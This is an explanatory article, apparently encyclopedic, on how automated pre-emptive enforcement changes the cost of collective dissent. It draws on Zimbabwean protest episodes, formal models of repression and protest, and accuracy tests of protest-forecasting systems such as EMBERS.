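# How automated pre-emptive enforcement changes the cost of collective dissent

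## What pre-emptive enforcement is and what dissent costs

Pre-emptive enforcement is action by an authority to stop a suspected breach of the law, or a protest, before it takes place. Examples include police detaining a known hooligan on the morning of a football match and a ministry fencing off a square the night before a march. Enforcement becomes automated as software takes over work that officials once did, such as finding targets, ranking them or acting against them. Political scientists, lawyers and computer scientists study automation and pre-emption together largely because of what the combination might do to collective dissent, which is open opposition that works only if many people take part, such as marches, strikes and mass refusals to pay or obey. A state that acts before most people have joined has only a few to deal with.

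### Zimbabwe, 2011 and 2018

On 19 February 2011 police in Harare, the Zimbabwean capital, arrested a group of trade unionists, students, lawyers and workers who had allegedly been watching footage of the protests that had just brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. *Zimbabwe* (2011), a statement by the global civil-society alliance CIVICUS, put their number at 45. They were charged with treason. At about the same time a Facebook page began calling for a "Million Citizen March" on 1 March against Robert Mugabe, who had led the country for 31 years. The page gave a time and meeting points at a park in Harare, the post office in Gweru and the art gallery in Bulawayo. On the eve of the march the government put armed soldiers on the streets of Harare and Bulawayo, according to VOA Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe Government Deploys Security Forces as Protest Marches Called* (2011). No crowd gathered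 for the march the next day.

Zimbabwe voted on 30 July 2018, and on 1 August demonstrators went into central Harare to demand the results. Soldiers and anti-riot police beat people and fired live ammunition. The official Commission of Inquiry (2018) counted six dead and 35 injured. One of the dead, Sylvia Maposa, was on her way home from work when soldiers shot her in the back. Eight years later, according to Human Rights Watch's *Still No Accountability for Zimbabwe's 2018 Abuses* (2026), the authorities had not arrested or prosecuted any member of the security forces.

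*Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) compares these two episodes to distinguish two ways a government can deal with dissent. Preventive repression keeps dissent from forming, for example by detaining organisers or closing squares in advance. Reactive repression uses force, arrest or punishment once dissent is visible. (The paper calls these "prevention" and "suppression".) The distinction is based on timing, so the 2018 shootings count as reactive even though they may well have kept people at home for years afterwards.

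Governments have reasons to prefer prevention. The United States expressed concern after the 2011 episode but imposed new sanctions after 2018. Force can also bring more people out to protest. Sun, Tyson and Ritter (2024) model this backlash as participation that occurs only because activists and bystanders observed the repression, so an arrest that nobody hears about cannot cause it. Some prevention is meant to be seen, however, as the soldiers were in 2011.

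Nobody knows whether the arrests and the soldiers stopped the 2011 march, which might have failed anyway. Mainstream Zimbabwean organisations had declined to endorse it, and nobody knew who had called it. Reuters, in the Mail & Guardian's *Zim tense over anti-Mugabe protests call* (2011), reported no unusual deployment in Harare on the day itself.

The same doubt applies to later episodes. When Harare emptied on the day of a protest call in March 2025, AP (2025) reported that the public had largely ignored the call. On 31 July 2026 the streets were quiet again, under a heavy police presence with armoured water cannon, after activists had called for protest against a constitutional amendment that lengthens the president's term. Obert Masaraure, a teachers' union leader, claimed the quiet as a victory, saying in CITE's *Church, civic leaders defend constitutional right to protest after July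 31 stay-away* that millions had heeded a call to stay at home. Empty streets can reflect a successful stay-away, fear or indifference. In *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, Ritter and Conrad (2016) state more generally that because governments and dissidents each act on what they expect the other to do, observable dissent is a poor guide to how much repression there is.

### Punishing, stopping, making impossible

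A state that objects to an act, whether a protest or anything else, can punish it afterwards, stop it beforehand, or make it impossible for anyone to do.

A speed camera punishes drivers after they have sped. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) describes how this process is almost fully automated in many countries, with the camera registering the offence and an agency printing and posting the fine. Fear of the fine prevents a good deal of speeding, but the choice remains the driver's, and someone racing to a hospital can decide that the fine is worth paying.

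Police who arrest someone on the way to a march are trying to prevent something they predict the person will do there. Because the person never reaches the march, no one learns whether the prediction was right. Some of the people police stop will have been wrongly flagged as threats.

If a would-be marcher's card is blocked when buying a coach ticket to the capital, joining the march becomes impossible, or nearly so. In the law review article *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Rich (2013) gave the name "impossibility structures" to government measures that aim to make a kind of forbidden conduct effectively impossible. In Rich's terms, ordinary law tells people that they "shouldn't" do something, while an impossibility structure means that they "can't". Rich's examples include cars that will not start for a drunk driver and shop databases that refuse a sale of explosives ingredients. Custers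 adds geofencing, software that keeps a drone from flying near an airport. The idea is older than the software. In the 1970s American regulators briefly required that new cars not start until the occupants had fastened their seatbelts, but Congress forbade the requirement after a public outcry.

So only the arrest and the block prevent the act itself. An arrest requires suspicion of a particular person, who can then demand that a court examine it. A block applies to everyone who attempts the act, without any need for suspicion, and Custers points out that there may be no human enforcer to argue with.

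A state can't easily make protest impossible, because people can nearly always leave their homes. But it can block what a protest needs, such as fare payments, group chats and access to public squares.

### What a protester stands to lose

The cost of dissent is everything a participant expects to lose by taking part, including the effort of organising. The most obvious part is expected punishment, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. In July 2026 Bhekimpilo Mbedzi, a Zimbabwean activist, posted a Facebook video urging people to join the demonstration on the 31st. Police arrested Mbedzi five days later. The charge, inciting an unlawful gathering, carries seven years in prison, according to Amnesty International's *Drop Charges Against Human Rights Defender* (2026).

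People who join a march, rather than call it, usually face a lower chance of punishment as the crowd grows, because police have limited officers, vans and cells. If police can arrest 50 people in a day and every arrest leads to a seven-year sentence, each person in a march of 50 can expect seven years. In a march of 5,000, the chance of arrest is one in a hundred, and the expected sentence drops to about 26 days. If police can make K arrests and n people turn up, each marcher's risk of arrest is roughly K/n once n is larger than K. The slogan of the 2011 march, which Pambazuka News' *Zimbabwe* (2011) recorded a week beforehand, expressed the same idea: "Power in numbers to remove dictatorship".

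A large crowd does not always protect its members, because it may frighten a government into shooting. The arithmetic also assumes that K stays fixed. If cameras could identify everyone in the square and software could then fine them all, K would grow with n, and the five-thousandth marcher would run the same risk as the first. Much of automation's possible effect on protest depends on whether K stays fixed.

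Acting early is another way around the arithmetic, because it catches people while n is still small. On 28 July 2026, three days before the planned demonstration, police arrested four villagers aged between 35 and 53 over a TikTok video, according to Zimbabwe Lawyers for Human Rights' *ZIM Authorities Ramp-Up Crackdown on Dissent* (2026). They and Mbedzi bore all the risk of the demonstration because there was no crowd yet to share it.

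The second part of the cost is organising, which means finding other people, agreeing a day, and paying for transport and placards. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, write that preventive repression makes this harder by disrupting the group, cutting its communications, making gathering more difficult and restricting its resources. They also stress that technology lowers the organisers' costs as well as the government's. The Facebook page of 2011 cost almost nothing to set up, but the police could also use it to see where and when people planned to gather. Organisers can plan in secret instead, which in the model of Andirin and colleagues costs them more but makes the regime less likely to thwart them.

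Protesting can also expose friends and family. The contacts in a protester's phone can lead police to people who never meant to march, and someone willing to risk their own job may not be willing to put a sister's job at risk.

Finally, dissenters risk standing alone. A person who turns up to find an empty square has taken the full risk and achieved nothing. People deciding whether to go know this, and they differ in their participation threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before they will join. On 1 March 2011 even Harare's other parks, normally packed, were largely empty, apparently because people feared being caught up in a protest. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful or harmless acts because they fear being watched or punished.

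### The steps that software can take over

A government that wants to stop something has to complete several tasks before an officer can make an arrest, and software can do some of them much more easily than others.

1. Collecting data. Dragu and Lupu report that authoritarian governments have scanned mobile networks with voice recognition, tracked people by GPS, read their messages, and used spyware to turn on laptop cameras and phone microphones.
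2. Identifying people, which means attaching a name to a face, a voice, a number plate or an account.
3. Ranking risk. Predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, belongs here. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a 2026 paper, describes surveillance feeding such systems and so enabling "anticipatory repression".
4. Choosing a response: a fine, a warning, a frozen account, a patrol car.
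5. Checking that officials carried it out, for instance by logging which alerts an officer answered and how quickly.

Software has gone furthest in the first three, and for minor traffic offences it often does the fourth as well. When the response is an arrest or a cordon, people usually still make the decision and always have to carry it out in person, and checking on them is mostly left to their superiors.

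Police follow-up remains a bottleneck. Custers notes that officers frequently switch off number-plate readers because they cannot follow up all the hits. Collecting data faster does little for a government whose police already ignore the alerts. Rulers also depend on agents to carry out repression, must pay them, and cannot be sure that they will obey, a problem Dragu and Lupu call agency loss. The extreme case is defection, when officials, police or soldiers refuse to carry out a ruler's orders. This makes the fifth step important, because an officer who would quietly have let a neighbour go home may not do so if a system records the omission.

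None of the Zimbabwean episodes needed this technology. An officer with a phone could have found the Facebook page of 2011 or the videos of 2026, and soldiers carried out the rest of the enforcement. *From Democracies to Autocracies* similarly argues that AI does not originate authoritarian practices but sharply cuts the money and labour that large-scale surveillance requires. A government can therefore treat more people as Mbedzi was treated.

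### What authorities let pass

Most legal systems leave many breaches unpunished, such as jaywalking, driving slightly over the speed limit and sharing music. Tolerated rule-breaking means breaches that authorities could punish but let pass, by choice or for lack of means. Its opposite is perfect enforcement, in which authorities prevent every breach or detect and punish it. Thomas (2024) argues that the state has a duty to enforce the law but also an obligation not to enforce it to the maximum. Custers also wants some room for breaches, but adds that people take rules less seriously when the gap between rule and practice is too wide.

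Protest often depends on this slack. The case against Mbedzi rests on the claim that the authorities had received no notice of the event. Police can either break up a march held without notice or let it go ahead, and their choice may depend on who is marching. Kenneth Mtata, a Zimbabwean clergyman, told CITE that over the past ten years the authorities had criminalised almost every protest except those of November 2017, the month of the coup that brought the current president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, to power. Authorities choose to tolerate protests that those in power can accept, but they tolerate others only because they lack the means to stop them, and cheap software erodes this second kind of tolerance.

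When a state stops dissent before anyone sees it, it is not obvious that society loses much besides the protest. Nobody died in Harare on 1 March 2011, the day of a planned march. Dragu and Lupu ask whether a world in which no protester is shot, because there are no protests, counts as a success or a failure for human rights. One possible loss is legal, since people have sometimes shown that a rule was wrong by breaking it. The worst is lock-in, a distribution of power that those subject to it can no longer change. Society may also lose knowledge. Zimbabweans can still hold the 2018 shootings against their government because they have the victims' names, an inquiry and a list of recommendations. In 2011 the park was empty, and no one, including the government, can say how many people would have come.

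## Formal models of protest when the state can act first

Nobody can observe a protest that never formed, so researchers often study pre-emptive enforcement with formal models. They make assumptions about what rulers and dissidents want and know, then work out what each would do. Most of these models build on one that does not include a government.

### One arrest, an empty square

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, set out to explain why two crowds with nearly the same opinions can behave in opposite ways. He defined a person's participation threshold as the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. The costs fall as the crowd grows, since more people share the risk of arrest.

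Granovetter describes 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by another with threshold 2, one person acts and 99 look on. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and "a demented troublemaker" among "solid citizens" in the second.

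In a group of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, each person joins a protest once that many others have joined. If police detain the person with threshold 0 beforehand, nobody starts the protest, although the other 99 are as willing to join as they were before. If police instead detain the person with threshold 50, the crowd grows to 50 and stops. Detaining one person at random would cut the protest by about half on average. Software that ranks people by risk is valuable to a government to the extent that it helps police do better than random selection.

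This crowd is unusually fragile because only one more person is ready to join at each step. Suppose two people have each threshold from 0 to 49. If police detain one of the two with threshold 0, the other still starts, the two with threshold 1 follow, and the crowd grows to 99. Any other single arrest has the same result. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general rule that everyone joins only if, for every number L smaller than the group, more than L people have thresholds of L or less. The paired crowd has more people than the rule requires at every L below 99. To keep it from starting, police would have to detain both people with threshold 0.

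If every person's threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before they join, rises by one, nobody in either crowd will go first and neither protest will start. The government can cause this without a list of names by making everybody a little more afraid, for example by putting soldiers on the streets the night before.

Removing organisers fails where many people are willing to protest, as in the paired crowd. Deterrence fails if some people cannot be frightened. If fear had doubled each threshold instead of adding one, the thresholds of zero would have stayed at zero, and all 100 members of the paired crowd would still have marched. Deterrence also leaves would-be protesters in place, so after every threshold has risen by one, a single newcomer with a threshold of 0 is enough to bring out all 100 people in either crowd. A government with both tools can frighten most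 people and detain the few it cannot frighten, which is roughly what Zimbabwe's government did in 2011.

The arrests may not have been what prevented a riot. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 people drawn at random from a city where 1 percent of residents had each threshold from 0 to 99. He calculated a 37 percent chance that a crowd would contain nobody with threshold 0, and a 14 percent chance that it would contain exactly one such person but nobody with threshold 1. So about half of these crowds would produce at most one rioter even without police involvement.

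Macy and Evtushenko also simulated people who behave somewhat randomly, sometimes joining before others have met their threshold and sometimes going home after. In crowds of 1,000, everyone joined within ten rounds, whereas without the randomness only about a quarter did on average. Outcomes in groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before. This suggests that detaining instigators works best against small groups, because in a large, discontented population someone will eventually go first by accident. But the simulations include no police, and the level of randomness is high. At the level they mostly use, someone in a crowd of 100 who wants one companion has a 45 percent chance of joining alone in any given round. People who expect to be arrested for going first would presumably be less likely to do so.

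All threshold models of this kind also assume that people join because others have, though evidence from Hong Kong suggests that some stay home when they expect a large turnout.

### Opinions that nobody can see

When every threshold is raised by one, the public square looks the same in a city full of opponents as in a contented city. In 1991 the economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. People engage in what he called preference falsification, professing an acceptable opinion while privately holding another. They weigh the discomfort of pretending against the penalty for speaking out, which shrinks as more people speak. A small event can therefore make a silent population openly hostile, and nobody predicts it because nobody knows the thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko list preference falsification among the explanations scholars have offered for the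 unexpected revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

Rulers, like everyone else, can misjudge how much support they have. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu give the example of Augusto Pinochet, whose government held a referendum in 1988 on extending its rule over Chile. After 15 years of repression, Pinochet was confident of winning, but he lost. Dragu and Lupu think that digital technology may help rulers judge their support more accurately. The Chinese government lets people criticise some of its policies online, which gives it a measure of its support, and removes posts that might help people gather. But this measure can be unreliable, because people who know that the authorities are analysing their posts can misrepresent their views.

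### A contest between a government and its opponents

Dragu and Lupu's model replaces the crowd with a single opposition group and adds a government that can act against it early.

1. The government chooses r, its preventive effort. More effort costs more and raises S(r), the probability that the government stops the opposition from organising in the first place.
2. At the same time the opposition chooses p, its effort to organise. If the government has failed to stop it, the opposition brings the government down with probability G(p), which rises with p.
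3. The government therefore falls with probability [1 − S(r)] × G(p). Staying in power is worth 1 to the government and losing it is worth 0. For the opposition it is the other way round. Each side subtracts the cost of its own effort.
4. Technology, written t, makes additional effort cheaper for both sides.

Each side increases its effort until the marginal cost equals the marginal benefit. For the government, the marginal benefit of prevention is S′(r) × G(p), the increase in its chance of stopping the opposition multiplied by the danger if it fails. For the opposition, the marginal benefit of organising is G′(p) × [1 − S(r)]. More organising therefore makes prevention more worthwhile, while more prevention makes organising less worthwhile.

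Better technology lowers the cost of both prevention and organising. The government does more prevention because it costs less, and because lower organising costs lead it to expect a more active opposition. Prevention also succeeds more often, since S depends only on r. The opposition's effort can rise or fall, because organising costs less but is more likely to fail.

Dragu and Lupu illustrate this with the simplest functions they can find. They set S(r) = r and G(p) = p, and let the two sides' efforts cost r²/2t and p²/2t. The government's best choice is then r = tp and the opposition's is p = t(1 − r), which together give p = t/(1 + t²) and r = t²/(1 + t²). Some values:

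| Technology (t) | Organising effort (p) | Chance that prevention succeeds (r) | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 6% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 20% | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 80% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 94% | 1% |

When technology is at a low level, improving it increases the danger to the government, which peaks at a t of about 0.58 and then falls. In the rows for 0.5 and 2, the opposition works equally hard, and a movement that escapes prevention has the same 40 percent chance of winning. But the government's overall risk drops from 32 percent to 8 percent. A researcher who looked only at movements that got going would wrongly conclude that technology had made no difference.

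Dragu and Lupu also consider technology that helps only one side. They suggest that a new messaging app may help only the opposition, if it gives the police no new abilities, and that facial recognition may help only the government. In the simple version, raising t from 1 to 4 for the opposition alone still increases prevention, from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance that the government falls drops from 25 percent to 16 percent. Raising t for the government alone lowers that chance to 4 percent. The government is most likely to survive if both sides get the better tools, because the greater threat makes it spend more on prevention. After that spending is subtracted, however, it is slightly worse off than if it alone had the tools.

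A government able to block a technology would ban it if it helped only the government's opponents. So when an autocracy with that power promotes a technology instead, Dragu and Lupu infer that the technology probably makes the government safer.

The conclusion that prevention rises holds for a wide range of functions. It does not require both sides to move at once, since Dragu and Lupu get the same results if the opposition has an imperfect view of what the government has done. But it does depend on other assumptions that may be false, so it may not apply to real governments.

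In Dragu and Lupu's model, prevention (r) can only reduce the chance of an organised opposition, so backlash is impossible by assumption. The model also assumes that technology never makes prevention harder, though strong encryption might. Dragu and Lupu consider laws that make prevention more expensive and conclude that they would lead to less prevention and more dissent. An encrypted messenger that the police cannot penetrate ought to have the same effect.

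The model treats the opposition as a single actor, so nobody in it waits to see what others do. It also assumes the government cannot act again once people are on the streets. A ruler who could easily disperse any crowd would have less reason to prevent one from forming.

Finally, t has no unit, so nobody can say whether buying facial recognition moves a country from 0.5 to 2 or from 0.5 to 0.6. The larger step would cut the government's risk by three quarters, and the smaller one would leave it unchanged.

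### Protests that take the state by surprise

Andirin and colleagues model a government that can act both before and after a protest begins. The opposition knows whether citizens have a grievance, and it can announce a protest for free or plan one in secret at some cost. The government uses whatever clues it picks up to decide whether to block the protest. If the protest happens anyway, the government can still use force.

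The government does best to block a protest whenever it believes the probability of that protest exceeds the cost of blocking divided by the damage the protest would do. If closing a public square costs a fifth of what a protest there would, the government closes it whenever it considers a protest more than 20 percent likely. Software that halved the cost of closing the square would lower the cutoff to 10 percent. Just above that cutoff, about nine in ten closures would fall on days when nobody was coming. Lowering the cost of blocking therefore produces more false positives, even if the government forecasts honestly and no less accurately than before.

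A government that blocks every protest whose probability exceeds some cutoff below 100 percent will always block an announced protest, which is certain to happen unless someone stops it. The opposition therefore has no reason to announce its protests, and those that take place are the ones the government thought unlikely. John Makumbe, a Zimbabwean political scientist, predicted this after the failed march of 2011, saying that when protest came "the state structure will be caught napping".

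Andirin and colleagues measured preventive repression by whether protests could be foreseen, reasoning that if people can see protests coming, the government must be letting them happen. They used security alerts issued from 2010 to 2019 by Crisis24, a firm that warns business clients about trouble abroad. Many of the alerts were about upcoming protests. The researchers scored a month as preventive if no alert had flagged a protest in advance. They scored reactive repression separately, from alerts that mentioned arrests or violence against protesters. In the average country, the alerts had predicted a little under half of all protest days, and about 27 percent of protest days involved force or arrests.

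This index counts a month without any protest as fully preventive, whether people were afraid or content, which is a problem because about half of all months in the average country had none. The alerts are also incomplete, and contained only 24 percent of the large-city protests in an expert's database for Iran. Andirin and colleagues checked the index against seven episodes of martial law or emergency rule, and found that it rose by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the restrictions began. In Thailand it stayed high on and off for months after the army formally lifted martial law in April 2015, which matches what Thai observers said at the time. The index was also often high in months when protests did break out, so it does not simply measure the absence of protest. However, the score is an upper limit on how preventive a government is, because a government may know of plans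 that Crisis24 missed and let them go ahead.

The model implies that if foreign governments punish the shooting of protesters but ignore the closing of squares, rulers will close more squares. The data fit that premise. Among 119 countries outside the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies, new sanctions over human rights or democracy came in well under one percent of months. They were about 79 percent more likely than that baseline in the month after a government used force or arrests against protesters. There was no such increase after preventive measures. However, the two estimates are so imprecise that Andirin and colleagues cannot rule out statistically that they are equal.

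One study examined how extra government revenue affects repression. Because revenue and repression can each affect the other, it used changes in the world prices of the commodities a country exports, which few governments control. Across 90 countries, a 10 percent rise in those prices raised the preventive repression score by about 4.5 percentage points. Reactive repression showed no similar pattern, and overall economic growth had no clear effect on prevention.

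This is consistent with governments doing more to prevent dissent when they can more easily afford it, but also with oil money making power more worth keeping. The index cannot separate the two explanations, and it does not record whether the money went on cameras, informers or fences. Chinese records of protests and of police purchases of facial recognition provide more direct evidence on the role of software.

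### How prevention can backfire

More checks on the road to a protest do not always reduce the number of protesters. *Preemptive Repression*, a 2019 paper by Kris De Jaegher and Britta Hoyer, analyses what Andirin and colleagues describe as the backlash effects of preventing dissidents from taking part. Prevention can backfire in this way without making anyone angrier.

Two people plan a protest that needs both of them. Police stop each traveller with some probability, but either can guarantee getting through by taking a long detour. The protest is worth 10 to each, and the detour costs 2. Someone who is stopped loses only the protest.

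Suppose a protest needs two people, each of whom values it at 10 and can avoid police checks by taking a detour. If police stop one traveller in ten, the detour is worth at most 1 to each person, which is less than it costs. Neither takes it, and both arrive 81 percent of the time. If police stop half of all travellers, the detour is worth 5 to someone who expects the other to take it and 2.5 to someone who does not. Both amounts exceed its cost, so both people take it and the protest is certain to go ahead. Stopping five times as many travellers therefore raises the chance of a protest from 81 to 100 percent.

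If they stop nine in ten, the protest can be certain or nearly impossible, depending on what the two believe about each other. Someone who expects the other to take the detour should take it as well, because it is then worth 9. If they expect the other to risk the main road, there is almost no chance that both will arrive, and the detour is worth only 0.9.

A government that uses software to step up light checks may thus end up with more protest. If it stops nearly everyone, it may suppress protest only by making dissidents doubt each other. Both results assume that travellers can take a detour. Face-recognition cameras on the back roads as well as the main one would raise the cost of the detour, and at a cost of 10 nobody would take it, however many travellers the police stopped.

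### Repression that nobody hears about

Repression provokes outrage only if people know about it, as in the model by Sun, Tyson and Ritter, so a government has a reason to hide what it does. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2026) works out what this implies for measuring repression.

In one model, activists decide whether to organise. If they do, the government can concede, repress them openly, or repress them in secret, which costs extra. The public sees concessions and open repression, but cannot tell secret repression from activists never having organised. It must then decide whether to protest without knowing whether the activists would make its life better or worse. A protest succeeds only if there are organised activists to lead it.

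When the public sees repression, it learns that somebody has organised. It also thinks somewhat worse of the activists, since the government finds it easier to give way to those the public would like. When there is no news, the public concludes that organised activists are less likely to exist, and is less inclined to protest. If repression becomes easier to hide, the government hides more of it and also represses more in total, because hidden repression serves it better than concession. Visible repression can therefore fall while the total rises, and an observer who counts only visible acts will think the government is becoming less repressive.

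For Titova and colleagues, concealment includes covert surveillance, subtle intimidation and trumped-up charges for non-political crimes. Automated surveillance could plausibly make the first two easier, though the model does not represent it separately.

Some evidence that hidden and open repression can move in opposite directions comes from Brazil's military government from 1964 to 1979. A truth commission later counted the political killings that the government had concealed, while the censorship of books was public at the time. In years with more killings, the censors tended to ban a smaller share of the books submitted to them, with a correlation of −0.45. The correlation is based on 16 annual observations and is significant only at the 10 percent level, and book bans are an odd stand-in for open repression in general.

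Titova and colleagues then estimate total repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025. Their formula is

R = 1 − [(q − q′)/(1 − q)] × (share of days with visible repression),

where q is how favourably the public views the opposition beforehand, q′ is how favourably it views the opposition after seeing repression, and R runs from 0 to 1. For q they use monthly approval ratings from VCIOM, a Russian polling organisation with ties to the government. For visible repression they use a database of reported attacks on civilians by state forces. Visible repression rose over the period, in line with the ratings of organisations such as Freedom House. R stayed close to 1 throughout, from which they conclude that the total was about as high in 2020 as in 2024, with more of it hidden in the earlier years.

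With this formula, R will usually be close to 1. If approval of the opposition falls from 30 to 28 percent in a month when half the days saw repression, R is 0.986. R is exactly 1 if approval does not change, or if nobody reported any repression that month, whether in Russia or Norway. Titova and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept, which is a fair description of the method.

There is a sound argument that easy concealment can make a worsening government look milder, and readers can check the conditions under which it holds. But the estimate of nearly 1 for how much Russia was hiding in 2020 comes mostly from the assumption that every activist would organise if repression did them no harm, and hardly at all from events in Russia.

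## Tests of software that detects or forecasts protest

In the model of Andirin and colleagues, a government closes a square when it thinks a protest is likely enough, so the accuracy of its forecasts matters a great deal. Software can make such forecasts from what people publish. One such system, EMBERS, began issuing daily warnings of unrest in ten Latin American countries in November 2012 and has a long public record of how well they performed. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for it, and a separate organisation, MITRE, scored its warnings.

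### How EMBERS made its forecasts

*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes five models that ran side by side. Between them, the models used tweets, news, blogs, Facebook event pages, exchange rates and counts of people using Tor, software that hides a user's location.

One model searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date, and excluded any tweet with fewer than 20 retweets. Another fed daily counts of protest-related words, along with economic and political data, into a regression that estimated the chance of unrest. A third, which used only Twitter data, started with a few words such as "protest" and "march" and kept adding words that appeared alongside them. This is how EMBERS detected in 2014 that Venezuelans were protesting about a shortage of toilet paper. Another model tracked topics as they spread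 from Twitter users to their followers, and a very simple one projected the pattern of the past three months forward.

A final program merged duplicate warnings, dropped weak ones and sent out about 40 a day. Each warning gave a date, a city, the kind of people who would protest, their reason and a probability.

To mark the warnings, MITRE's analysts read newspapers and listed the protests that had actually taken place. They could pair a warning with a protest in the same country if the predicted date was within seven days of the real one, and they could use each protest only once. Precision is the share of warnings that found a partner, and recall is the share of protests that did. Lead time is the number of days between the warning and the newspaper report of the protest. A quality score gave up to one point each for getting the date, place, group and reason right. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues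 (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, report how the scores changed:

| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | IARPA's target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Lead time (days) | 3.9 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 7 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The impressive precision and recall may partly reflect a generous rule for pairing warnings with protests. In a country with protests most days, a system could score well on both by sending about the right number of warnings each week, without knowing much about any particular protest. The country figures in the 2014 paper, which cover a single month, are consistent with this. Overall, precision was 0.69 and recall 0.82. In Brazil, EMBERS caught every protest on the list, but fewer than half of its warnings matched a protest. In Paraguay, every warning matched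 a protest, but the system missed about a third of the protests.

The quality score is a better measure of how well EMBERS forecast protests. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared EMBERS with a simple method that assumed protests would continue at the rate of the past three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher out of 4, and a full point higher when a warning also had to fall within 300 kilometres of the protest.

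### Planned protests and sudden ones

Muthiah and colleagues say that the largest protests are usually planned. Parties, unions and student groups have to tell thousands of people where to go and when, and EMBERS could read these public announcements. It did worse with protests whose causes were well known but whose timing was not. In June 2013 the Brazilian government raised bus fares from 3 reais to 3.20, and millions of people eventually protested over the increase and many other grievances. EMBERS missed the start of the protests but then forecast their growth and spread quite well, with about 68 percent of its warnings coming from the model that looked for announcements.

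Some of the other misses came from trouble reading dates. Protesters in Mexico chose 1 December 2014, the second anniversary of the president's swearing-in, and wrote the date on Twitter as "#1Dmx". EMBERS could not recognise this as a date, and it forecast a nationwide protest that day but not the cities or the scale. When around a million Brazilians marched in March 2015, it underestimated the numbers, partly because the developers had recently installed a new tool for reading dates and had made its Portuguese rules by translating the Spanish ones.

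*From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) reviews a similar finding from Egypt. Weber and colleagues tested several possible signs of coming protest on Egyptian Twitter during the Arab Spring, including the general volume of political talk. Only a rise in tweets explicitly about future protests helped with prediction.

EMBERS sent its warnings to American analysts, who were not blocking protests in Brazil, so Brazilian organisers had no reason to hide from it. If a government used the same software to block every march it forecast, organisers would have a reason to stop announcing marches, as the model of Andirin and colleagues predicts. The precision of 0.87 was measured while nobody acted on the warnings, so it is probably close to the best case for pre-emptive enforcement.

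Muthiah and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such a system, but they hope that a government which sees a protest coming might deal with the grievance instead, and that a dictator who knew more about public feeling might negotiate a way out of power. The scores provide no evidence about which of these a government would choose.

### Newer tests

Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti built a system to forecast roadblocks, a common form of protest in Bolivia, from weekly and yearly patterns and the headlines of several hundred thousand news articles. They tested it on 1,762 days between 2021 and 2026, using only information available before each day. When forecasting one day ahead, the system gave a day with a roadblock a higher probability than a day without one 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

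The system's reported Brier score was 0.220, against 0.247 for a version that used only the time patterns. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. Roadblocks occurred on about 40 percent of days, so forecasting a 40 percent chance every day would score 0.24. The time patterns alone were therefore no better than that constant forecast, and adding news made the forecasts about 8 percent better than the constant one.

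Forecasting seems to be easier when protest is already under way. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) uses recent events to predict the next wave of protest during that uprising. The best model accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in data it had not seen, and violent force against protesters was among the strongest predictors. Like EMBERS in Brazil, the model could follow a movement that had begun, but a government that wants to act first needs to know when one will begin.

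Researchers have also tested large language models, though on a wider range of events than protests. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reviews several of these tests. ForecastBench, from 2024, found that the models did substantially worse than expert human forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. EvolveCast, from 2025, found that models given new evidence usually changed their forecasts too little, which would be a drawback when a protest was growing fast. The models of 2024 are far behind those a government could use now. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tested newer models, found that their probabilities were well calibrated but had room for improvement shortly before an event is decided, when police would most want the forecast.

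Testing these models on past events is also difficult because their training data may include the outcomes. According to *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, telling a model to pretend it does not know the outcome does not reliably solve this. EMBERS avoided the problem by sending its warnings before the events.

None of the newer tests repeats MITRE's, so nobody can measure how much accuracy has changed since 2016. Software has clearly become better at interpreting text. The EMBERS team had to compile a dictionary of protest phrases, whereas the Bolivian system used a model that could sort headlines into categories such as "March or roadblock announcement" without training on labelled Bolivian examples. A current language model would probably recognise "#1Dmx" as a date. It is much less clear that any of these systems could predict which rise in bus fares will bring out a million people.

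These systems also relied on public sources. A police force that can track phones or see coach bookings has better data than any of these researchers had, and may make better forecasts. Police forces do not usually publish how accurate their forecasts are.

### Faces, places and future organisers

Police can use software to confirm a known face, forecast unrest in a place, or pick future organisers out of a population. The difficulty of each task depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing searched for is among the people or days searched.

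Suppose police use face recognition software on 100 people they have stopped, half of whom are wanted. If the software is right 99 percent of the time for both wanted people and others, it will flag 49 or 50 of the wanted people and perhaps one of the others, so nearly every flag will be correct. Forecasts about places are harder to get right, but unrest is often common enough for a weak forecast to be of some use, as with Bolivia's roadblocks.

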